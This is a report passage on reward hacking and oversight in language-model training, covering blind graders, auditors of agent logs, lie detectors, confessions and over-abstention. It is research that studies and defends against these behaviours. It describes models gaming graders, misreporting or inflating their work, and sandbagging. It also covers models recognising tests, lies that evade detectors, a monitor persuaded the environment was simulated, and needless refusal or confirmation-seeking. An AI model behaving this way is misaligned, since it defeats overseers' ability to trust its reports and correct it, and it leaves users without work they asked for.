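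- **Visual reliance:** accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the random one.
- **Blank drop:** accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the grey square.
- **Image sensitivity:** how often the answer changes when the random image replaces the real one, whether or not either answer is right.
- **Hallucinated visual reasoning:** the share of responses that describe something in the image but give the same answer with the random image.

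| Model | Accuracy | Visual reliance | Blank drop | Image sensitivity | Hallucinated visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 13.0 points | 48.2% | 38% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 11.5 points | 50.0% | 40% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 12.5 points | 39.8% | 43% |

The model trained with images was the most accurate and the least sensitive to images. Its gain in accuracy is about nine questions out of 400, which could easily be chance. The fall in sensitivity is about 34 answers, which is harder to dismiss as chance. But reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the fall, since the model trained on text had the highest sensitivity of the three.

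Zafar and colleagues go too far in concluding that 60.2% of the image-trained model's answers do not depend on the image at all. One of their questions is "Is the liver normal?", and the right answer may be yes for both the original image and its replacement. If half the right answers to such questions are yes, a model that read every image perfectly would change its answer on only about half of the swaps.

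Sensitivity can also drop because a model changes its answers at random less often. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, sensitivity fell from 43% to 29% after training with images, while visual reliance rose from 9 to 17 points. The trained model changed fewer answers, but more of the changes were from right to wrong, as they should be when the image is wrong. Testing with a re-encoded image, as in the test of graders, would have shown how many changes were random.

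In the paper, the text-trained model did better on pathology questions with random images (65%) than with the right ones (56%). But with 100 questions, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 21 points worse with the right images to 5 points better, so there may be no real effect.

Cohere Labs Community presents the 38 to 43% rate of hallucinated visual reasoning as a share of visual claims, but in the paper it is a share of all responses. Among responses that made a visual claim, the answer stayed the same with the random image in 53 to 61%. Even in those responses, the claim may have been true, since the measure does not involve checking it against the image.

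A policy can fail this test even with a good grader if it could guess the answers from the text. Passing doesn't show that the grader was good either, because a policy can keep using images as it did before training. To find out what the policy learned from images during training, a developer can train a second copy on blank images, like the grey rectangles that Ye and colleagues used, and subtract its gain from the gain with real images. On their plots with 20 labelled points, the difference was 36 points, with a 95% interval of 27.5 to 44.5.

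### Rescoring outputs as training goes on

During training, a developer can take a random sample of outputs at regular intervals and have a judge with more evidence score them again. The newly rewarded failure rate is one such measure, but a simple comparison of pass rates is often enough. Here is an invented example with 200 outputs at each stage, where the training grader can't see the charts and the judge can:

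| Training step | Passed by the grader | Passed by the judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| 100 | 130 | 118 | 12 |
| 200 | 160 | 116 | 44 |
| 300 | 182 | 94 | 88 |

The policy's reward is highest at step 300, but the judge passes hardly more answers there than before training. The gap of 8 at the start matters less, because it may only mean that the grader is more lenient. The warning sign appears at step 200, where the reward has risen sharply but the judge's pass rate has not.

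*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the same pattern in a small language model trained to replace digits according to rules. The verifier rewarded correct answers and hacks equally, and the reward rose during training while correctness fell. When the researchers checked some accepted answers and used the results to correct the training signal, correctness rose, even when they checked only a quarter. Checking only accepted answers saves effort but can't reveal good answers that the verifier rejected.

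The choice of which responses to check affects whether the checks stop hacking. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compares ways of spending a limited number of checks while training on programming problems. Checking the groups of responses where hacks earned the most reward removed hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups at random, with the same penalty, left 36 to 52% of responses hacking at the end, compared with 53% without checks. The targeted checks also used about half as many labels. The sample for estimating the gap should still be random, because a sample chosen to contain hacks makes hacking look more common than it is.

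A developer can detect hacking by comparing the first and last checkpoints, but has to compare more of them to find when it began. In the case studies in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI agent found a checkpoint without the suspicious pattern and a later one with it, then narrowed the interval between them to locate the onset. With 30 saved checkpoints, halving the interval each time takes about five comparisons if the hack persists once it appears.

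A gap also doesn't show why the policy's score is too high. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent has to check orders against delivery records. Its visible score is the fraction of orders on its list that it has marked complete. Three scripted runs with six orders had the same gap:

| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Score after repair |
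|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six and made honest mistakes on three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Finished three but marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finished three and took the others off its list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The repair puts the missing orders back on the list, or clears the marks for work that wasn't done, and then recalculates the score. If the score falls, the agent's action had inflated it. The method identifies what raised the score, but not whether the agent took a deliberate shortcut or was confused. Someone also has to know about the trick before they can undo it.

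### Auditing a grader with worthless answers

Before training, a developer can give the grader worthless answers and count how many it accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how well this count predicts later hacking. Their judges check answers to maths problems against a reference answer, so they have the evidence they need, but some still accept answers with no mathematical content.

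The researchers tried 14 kinds of worthless answer on 471 problems with each of seven judges. A judge's acceptance rate says nothing about whether the policy will ever produce such an answer, so they also sampled the starting policy 4,000 times for each set of problems. They then calculated what they call exposure. With 256 responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded answers of one kind at each step is

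$$256 \times p \times a$$

where p is the share of the policy's responses that are of this kind and a is the share of them that the judge accepts. Suppose the policy produces one kind 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of those answers. That gives about 1.2 rewarded answers per step. If the policy produces another kind 3% of the time and the judge accepts 60%, the figure is 4.6. The first is the judge's worse flaw, but the policy will probably exploit the second one sooner.

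Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of answer they exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Acceptance rates predicted which kinds a policy would exploit at all better than which it would exploit first. They ranked an exploited kind above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

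A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but they exploited the model it was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one of three.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The researchers trained with GRPO, and in a group of eight responses to the same problem where the judge accepts a fraction q, each accepted one gets a training signal of

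$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, that response gets a training signal of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of those gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, the only answer the judge accepts may be a worthless one, in which case training reinforces it strongly.

The prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of four runs with one set-up, another kind of worthless answer took over later, although its exposure started below 1.5. The researchers also had to add the worthless answers to the policy's earlier training. The original policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and without the added answers, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The results therefore show which flaw a policy will exploit if it already produces such answers, but they are little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

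For an uninformed grader, the most important worthless answer to test is a fluent wrong one, which the policy produces without anyone planting it. Suppose a policy confidently misreads 8% of sales charts and the grader accepts 95% of those answers. The exposure is then about 19 per step. That is ten times the lowest exposure of any kind of answer that policies exploited first in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, though that level may not carry over to charts. A developer can measure the acceptance rate by changing the number in correct answers and counting how many still pass. An audit can't find flaws that nobody thought to include. The grader may also do worse once a policy is training against it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its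 success during training.

### Lie detectors

A policy may have read the March bar as 40 and still written 60. A grader that sees only the text can't detect this, but the policy's internal activity may differ when it writes something that contradicts its reading. A lie detector for language models is a small classifier trained to recognise such differences.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a lie detector to decide who scores each answer. Each training example has a truthful and a deceptive answer. An expensive labeller who can recognise the lie scores the answers that the detector flags, and a cheap labeller scores the rest. In the simulation, an undetected lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the formula that converts reward differences into preferences, an undetected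 lie is preferred to the truthful answer 73% of the time, and a detected lie only 12% of the time. A reward model is trained on these preferences and is then used to train the policy.

The researchers set the detector to catch 99% of the lies in its labelled data. After training, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but even 14% is high, because a detector that still caught 99% of lies would miss lies in at most 1% of responses. Training therefore seems to have moved the policy towards lies that the detector misses, although GPT-4o classified the responses as deceptive or not, and its mistakes may account for some of the figure.

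A stricter detector also flags more honest answers. False alarms rose to impractical levels when the detector and the policy were trained on different kinds of data. A developer therefore needs examples of known lies on the same kind of task, which may be hard to get if nobody can check the answers.

In the main dataset, the prompt always gives the model the relevant facts. But a policy that guesses without reading the chart may have no internal record of the right number for its answer to contradict. Lie detectors are therefore better suited to finding concealment than honest mistakes.

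### Model auditors of agent logs

Reading transcripts by hand is too slow for large numbers of agent runs, so developers use language models as auditors. Hall and Thompson published a pilot study of such auditors, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, in October 2026. They reran tests by the evaluator METR, using both older models and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra. With the auditors set to flag 5% of innocent runs, the strongest caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

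OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports a 98% catch rate for reward hacking with GPT-5, and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio depends on how common the misbehaviour is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. If 2% of 100,000 sessions are bad, an auditor with a 98% catch rate finds 1,960 of the 2,000 bad sessions. If it also flags 5% of the innocent sessions, that adds 4,900 false alarms, so about seven in ten flags are wrong.

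Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors are more useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is than for catching every case. With a known catch rate and false-alarm rate, the estimate is

$$\text{share of bad runs} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

In the example, the auditor flags 6.86% of sessions, and the formula correctly gives 2%. But when a behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the real false-alarm rate were 6% instead of the assumed 5%, the estimate would be about 3%.

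Another limitation of the 98% is that the dataset probably omits reward hacks that left no trace in either the score or the transcript. METR found the 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking through anomalous scores, keyword searches and automated screening, and people then reviewed each run (METR, 2025). The sandbagging examples mostly come from models that METR had instructed to underperform, and METR warns that transcripts probably can't reveal some sandbagging at all.

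Monitors can also describe a trick without flagging it. Kezendirane gave monitors the full log of an agent that raised its completion score by adding easy, unrelated orders to its list and completing them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of 25 such runs, even when its instructions said to flag any action that raised the score without real progress. Most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 honest ones, but every explanation incorrectly described the agent as having removed orders. Its flags would be useful, but anyone relying on its explanations would look for the wrong problem.

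Gemini caught 11 of 14 attempts at tricks that the instructions did name, and wrongly flagged 3 of 35 honest failures. A program with two rules caught all 14 with one false alarm, but missed the unfamiliar trick completely. Extra evidence helps only if the auditor can interpret it. Under one set of instructions, Llama's false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20 out of 35 when it received a list of changes to the system's state as well as the log.

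### Auditors that lack the evidence

An auditor that lacks the same evidence as the grader has the same problem. If 100 answers about March sales look equally convincing, but 80 are right and 20 are wrong, an auditor that sees only the questions and answers has no reason to flag one rather than another. If it flags a quarter of them, it will on average catch 5 wrong answers and raise 20 false alarms. Whatever share it flags, it will on average flag that share of both the right and the wrong answers. A more capable model does no better unless it happens to know the sales figures.

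Such an auditor may also make the grader look reliable. If a developer uses it to rescore training outputs, both models approve the same convincing mistakes, and the gap between their scores stays small while the policy gets worse. In Kezendirane's task, an agent that removes unfinished orders from its list can write a literally true report, so an auditor needs the log to see that the orders are gone.

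An auditor that has the evidence may still rely on the agent's account of it. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) discusses Anthropic's review of cybersecurity incidents in which Claude's reasoning had persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results. But METR found that reasoning was important for detecting sandbagging, so removing it isn't always better. A developer can run the auditor with and without the reasoning and examine the cases where the verdicts differ.

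Training an auditor can reintroduce the problem, because the auditor then has a grader of its own. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded auditors for investigating other models, some of which had planted hidden behaviours. Under two simple rewards, the auditors learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to find, because without them the auditors raised too many false alarms.

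## Rewarding models for saying that evidence is missing

When a policy cannot read the sales chart, it should usually say so. In the bar-chart example, training eliminated that answer because the grader scored it at 0 and a confident guess at 0.9. A developer can raise the reward for admitting that the chart is unreadable, but whether this helps depends on what the grader can see.

### When guessing pays

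Suppose an admission earns a. A guess earns 1 if the grader accepts it, which happens with probability p, and costs c if the grader rejects it. Guessing pays when

$$p - (1-p)c > a, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

If a and c are both zero, any chance of acceptance makes a guess worthwhile. With c = 1 and a = 0, guessing is worthwhile only when p is above 50%, and increasing a to 0.5 raises that threshold to 75%.

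An informed grader accepts only right answers, so p is the policy's actual chance of being right. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time on a legible chart and 20% of the time on a blurred one. With a penalty of c = 1 for wrong answers, answering earns an average of 0.8 on the legible chart and −0.6 on the blurred one. Any abstention reward a between these values teaches the policy to answer when it can read the chart and to say so when it can't.

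A grader that cannot see the chart may accept 95% of plausible answers whether or not the chart is legible. If an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer earns −1, and saying that the evidence is missing earns a, then answering earns 0.9 on average in both cases. The policy therefore always answers when a is below 0.9 and never answers when a is above 0.9. No value of a makes it answer only when the chart is legible. Changing the penalty for a rejected answer from 1 to a larger value c doesn't help either. With a = 0, c would have to exceed 19 to stop the policy from guessing about illegible charts, and that would also stop it from answering questions about legible ones.

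The developer can avoid this problem by removing the evidence on purpose. If the prompt contains no chart, every specific sales figure is a guess, and a text-only grader can reject it because it only has to tell an answer from an admission that the chart is missing. For guesses, p falls to about zero, so even a small reward is enough to make admissions the better choice.

### Training on tasks with something missing

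OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes giving the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks that needed network access or hardware the model didn't have, or were too large to finish. In others, the tools were disabled or returned error codes. Other requests had something important removed, such as the image that a question was about.

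The company then compared GPT-5 with o3 on similar tests. For the missing-image test, it took the images out of CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. These are the shares of responses classed as deceptive:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart question with the image removed | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing task with a broken tool | 61% | 11% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

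The drops are large, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the comparison includes no version of GPT-5 without this training. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable and underspecified questions, GPT-5 correctly abstained on 53%, compared with 44% for o3. This much smaller gain suggests that the training carried over only partly to other kinds of missing information.

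A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive in conversations representative of real use. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The share of correct flags is probably lower in real use if deception is rarer there than in the test set.

### The relapse in GPT-5.2

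Four months later, some of these rates had risen again. OpenAI reported these figures for GPT-5.2 and its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Image removed, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding task | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Prompts like those that had drawn deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
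| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes the missing-image result partly to strict output rules, such as the integer-only prompts mentioned earlier. With the lenient prompts, which didn't have those rules, the rate still rose by 19.9 points, more than a third of the 54.5-point rise with the strict ones. Some of the lenient prompts may also have discouraged GPT-5.2 from saying that the image was missing, but the model seems to have become more likely to answer without an image for some other reason as well.

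Unlike GPT-5.2, which weighted the format heavily, GPT-5.1 had almost the same rate under both kinds of rule. A strict format therefore does not by itself force a model to invent an answer.

The coding result may be less serious. In some of those tasks, the request didn't match the code GPT-5.2 was working on, and it tried to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this unintended but arguably benign, since the model made a real attempt instead of falsely claiming success.

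GPT-5's 9% and GPT-5.1's 34% are not directly comparable because the earlier test counted responses classed as deceptive, while the later one counted any attempt at an answer. For example, the response "The image is missing, but charts like this usually peak in summer" attempts an answer but is not deceptive.

The fall in the overall rate in production traffic is consistent with the rise on missing images. If one conversation in a thousand lacked a needed image, a jump from 34% to 89% on those conversations would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

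### System cards from 2026

OpenAI found that some kinds of deception were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, and others less common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, will misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. The simulated conversations behind this forecast showed none of the calculator hacking first seen in GPT-5.1. But the simulations excluded conversations with images, so they provide no evidence about how the model behaves when an image is missing.

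In separate tests with unreliable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes recognised in its reasoning that a tool was unavailable, and even planned to say so, but then presented unverified work as complete in its final answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases. A developer who rewards a model for admitting that evidence is missing therefore has to check that the admission appears in the final answer.

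OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a clearer improvement. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra, and it failed to mention an unavailable search tool ten times as often. On slightly updated versions of the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did these things nearly 8 and nearly 16 times as often, respectively, as the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to draw out dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it, so these results are not estimates of how often the models mislead users.

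Astra may also have recognised some of the tests. When the evaluator Apollo Research tested it for deception and sabotage at maximum effort, its reasoning mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. A task that obviously needs a search but comes without a working search tool is also easy to recognise as a test.

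None of these three cards reports a missing-image test under vision, hallucinations or alignment, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed GPT-5.2's relapse.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs similar tests under the name "input hallucination". Some prompts ask the model to use a tool it doesn't have, and others refer to material that isn't there. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of the tool prompts and 93.8% of the missing-context prompts. The best scores from earlier Claude models were 61.8% and 80.8%. Those models often wrote fake tool calls and made up the results, as if a real shell or database had returned them. Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

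Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% and 91.8%. The news article that gives these figures, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), also calls them hallucination rates, which reverses their meaning. Anthropic's labels may have contributed to the confusion. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out a plot in the Mythos Preview card whose caption suggests that the model hallucinates most, while the plot's title and context suggest the opposite.

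Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. A Digital Applied (2026) blog post about the Claude Fable 5 system card reports a dishonest code summary rate of 4.6% for that model, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Both companies show a trend towards more admissions, but their tests differ too much to rank the companies.

In all these tests, the evaluator knows that evidence has been withheld from the policy. The tests show whether a policy reports an obvious gap, but not whether the graders used in training could see the charts that were present. A policy could admit that every deleted chart is missing and still confidently misread the March bar, because a blind grader always accepted its readings. A high failure rate doesn't prove that the grader was blind either, as the effect of output rules on GPT-5.2 shows.

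### Graders that decline to score

A grader can also abstain. If it can't tell whether March sales were 40 or 60, it can return "cannot verify" instead of guessing, and the training program then gives no reward. OpenAI's fact-checking grader and VeriCUA can both abstain, but they judged finished outputs, and using such graders to set rewards raises a further problem.

Suppose that a verified right answer earns 1, a verified wrong one costs c, and an answer the grader cannot verify earns u. A policy that can choose how checkable its answer is faces the same decision as before, with u in place of a. It gains by being vague whenever its chance of being right is below

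$$\frac{u+c}{1+c}$$

With u = 0 and c = 1, that threshold is 50%. A research agent that is 40% sure of a figure would lose 0.2 on average by citing a page the grader can open, but nothing by attributing the figure to "industry sources". When wrong answers carry a penalty, giving zero reward for claims the grader cannot check can therefore encourage an unsure agent to make them.

A developer can encourage an agent to admit that evidence is missing by rewarding an honest admission more than an unverifiable answer. If an admission gets a reward of 0.2 and an unverifiable answer gets 0, an agent that couldn't confirm a figure does better to say so. This works if the grader can verify good answers. If the grader never sees any charts, every reading of a chart gets 0 and every admission gets 0.2, so the agent learns to stop reading charts.

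If admissions also receive zero reward, all the rewards are equal and training changes nothing. That is still better than rewarding confident guesses, and the developer can count the declined scores to learn which evidence to supply. If the grader declines to score most outputs for a task, the developer can send them to a grader that has the chart, or leave the task out of training.

The grader must also recognise when it lacks evidence. The people watching the robot hand failed to do this, but a text-only grader can at least follow an instruction to decline questions about images.

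### Confessions

Another method leaves the reward for the answer unchanged and has the policy write a separate report on the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents this method as an early proof of concept. After the policy answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and describe any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty. A policy that cheated keeps its reward for the answer and gets more reward for admitting that it cheated.

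Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honest confessions should earn more reward even if the judge grading them is fallible. Suppose a coding task is so hard that a genuine attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time, so the trick earns more. A denial in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But the policy can easily show how the trick worked, which is easy for the judge to check. As long as the judge accepts the true account more than half the time, confessing earns more than denying.

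OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. In one task, the policy had to write a letter from a chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the policy learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The weak judge rated the policy's answers as increasingly accurate, while a stronger judge rated them as less accurate. The weak judge also scored the policy's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the policy reported nearly every failure.

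This is good evidence that confessions can withstand a judge with poor judgement, but it doesn't show what happens when the judge lacks the evidence. The judge here had the whole letter, so when a confession identified the faulty sentence, the judge could recount it. A judge without the tool log cannot check a confession to an invented search in this way. To that judge, "I never searched" and "I searched and found 40" may be equally believable, in which case a true confession has no advantage. If the judge tends to believe admissions, the policy could even learn to confess to things it didn't do.

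A policy also can't confess to something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an error the model hadn't detected. For example, a policy that confidently misreads the March bar as 60 won't report the mistake.

The main result is that, on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in a fifth of its responses, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

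Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made the model much more likely to name its misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure, but changed little when the model had behaved well. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where confessions seemed to get worse. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to keep its score below the level that would have blocked its deployment.

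The judge needs no labels for whether the policy complied, so developers could add confessions to all their training tasks. But confessions reveal misbehaviour without preventing it. An invented sales figure still earns its full reward, and if the developer used the confession to take that reward away, training would again discourage confessing. Barak and colleagues also note that confessions may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about but that the model's ordinary reasoning might reveal.

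### Abstaining too often

A policy can learn to abstain even when it has the evidence, much as the refusal-phrase rule rewarded refusing every request more than answering every one. Tests with missing evidence can't detect this, because a model that never answered anything would score perfectly on all of them. OpenAI gives a similar warning about GPT-6 Luna, whose higher scores for resisting harmful requests may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate ones.

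The risk is greatest when the policy can't tell whether the task is possible. Suppose that, as far as the policy can tell, a task is impossible with probability m, and that it would solve a possible one with probability q. A correct solution earns 1, and so does admitting that an impossible task is impossible. Everything else earns 0. Attempting the task earns (1 − m)q on average and giving up earns m, so giving up pays when

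$$m > \frac{q}{1+q}$$

For a missing image, m is close to 0 or 1, and the rule does little harm. For a coding task, m can be anywhere in between. If the policy would solve 20% of the possible tasks of a certain kind, giving up earns it more expected reward once it estimates that more than about 17% of all tasks of that kind are impossible. This trains the policy to call hard tasks impossible. The developer can reduce this effect by rewarding admissions less, or by making each obstacle easy enough for the policy to identify and requiring the admission to name it.

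OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, show that abstaining more often can greatly reduce errors with only a small loss of accuracy. Without web access, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, leaving 1% unanswered. Its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, leaving 52% unanswered. Its accuracy was 2 points lower than o4-mini's, but its error rate was 49 points lower. GPT-5-thinking-mini therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4% of the credit for a right one. On a leaderboard that counted only right answers, o4-mini would still rank higher.

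Agents can abstain needlessly by asking for permission. The GPT-5.6 system card describes "unnecessary confirmation-seeking as task avoidance", in which an agent asks the user to confirm a task that is already clear and needs no approval. A grader that reads only the final message may misclassify this as caution. To recognise it, the grader needs information about what the user had already authorised and whether the agent could have continued.

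A developer can test for both errors on charts by asking each question twice, once with the chart and once without it. Suppose a policy flags 95% of the deleted charts as missing but also flags 30% of the legible ones as unreadable. A test that used only deleted charts would show a 5% failure rate and would not detect that the policy also fails to answer questions about legible charts.
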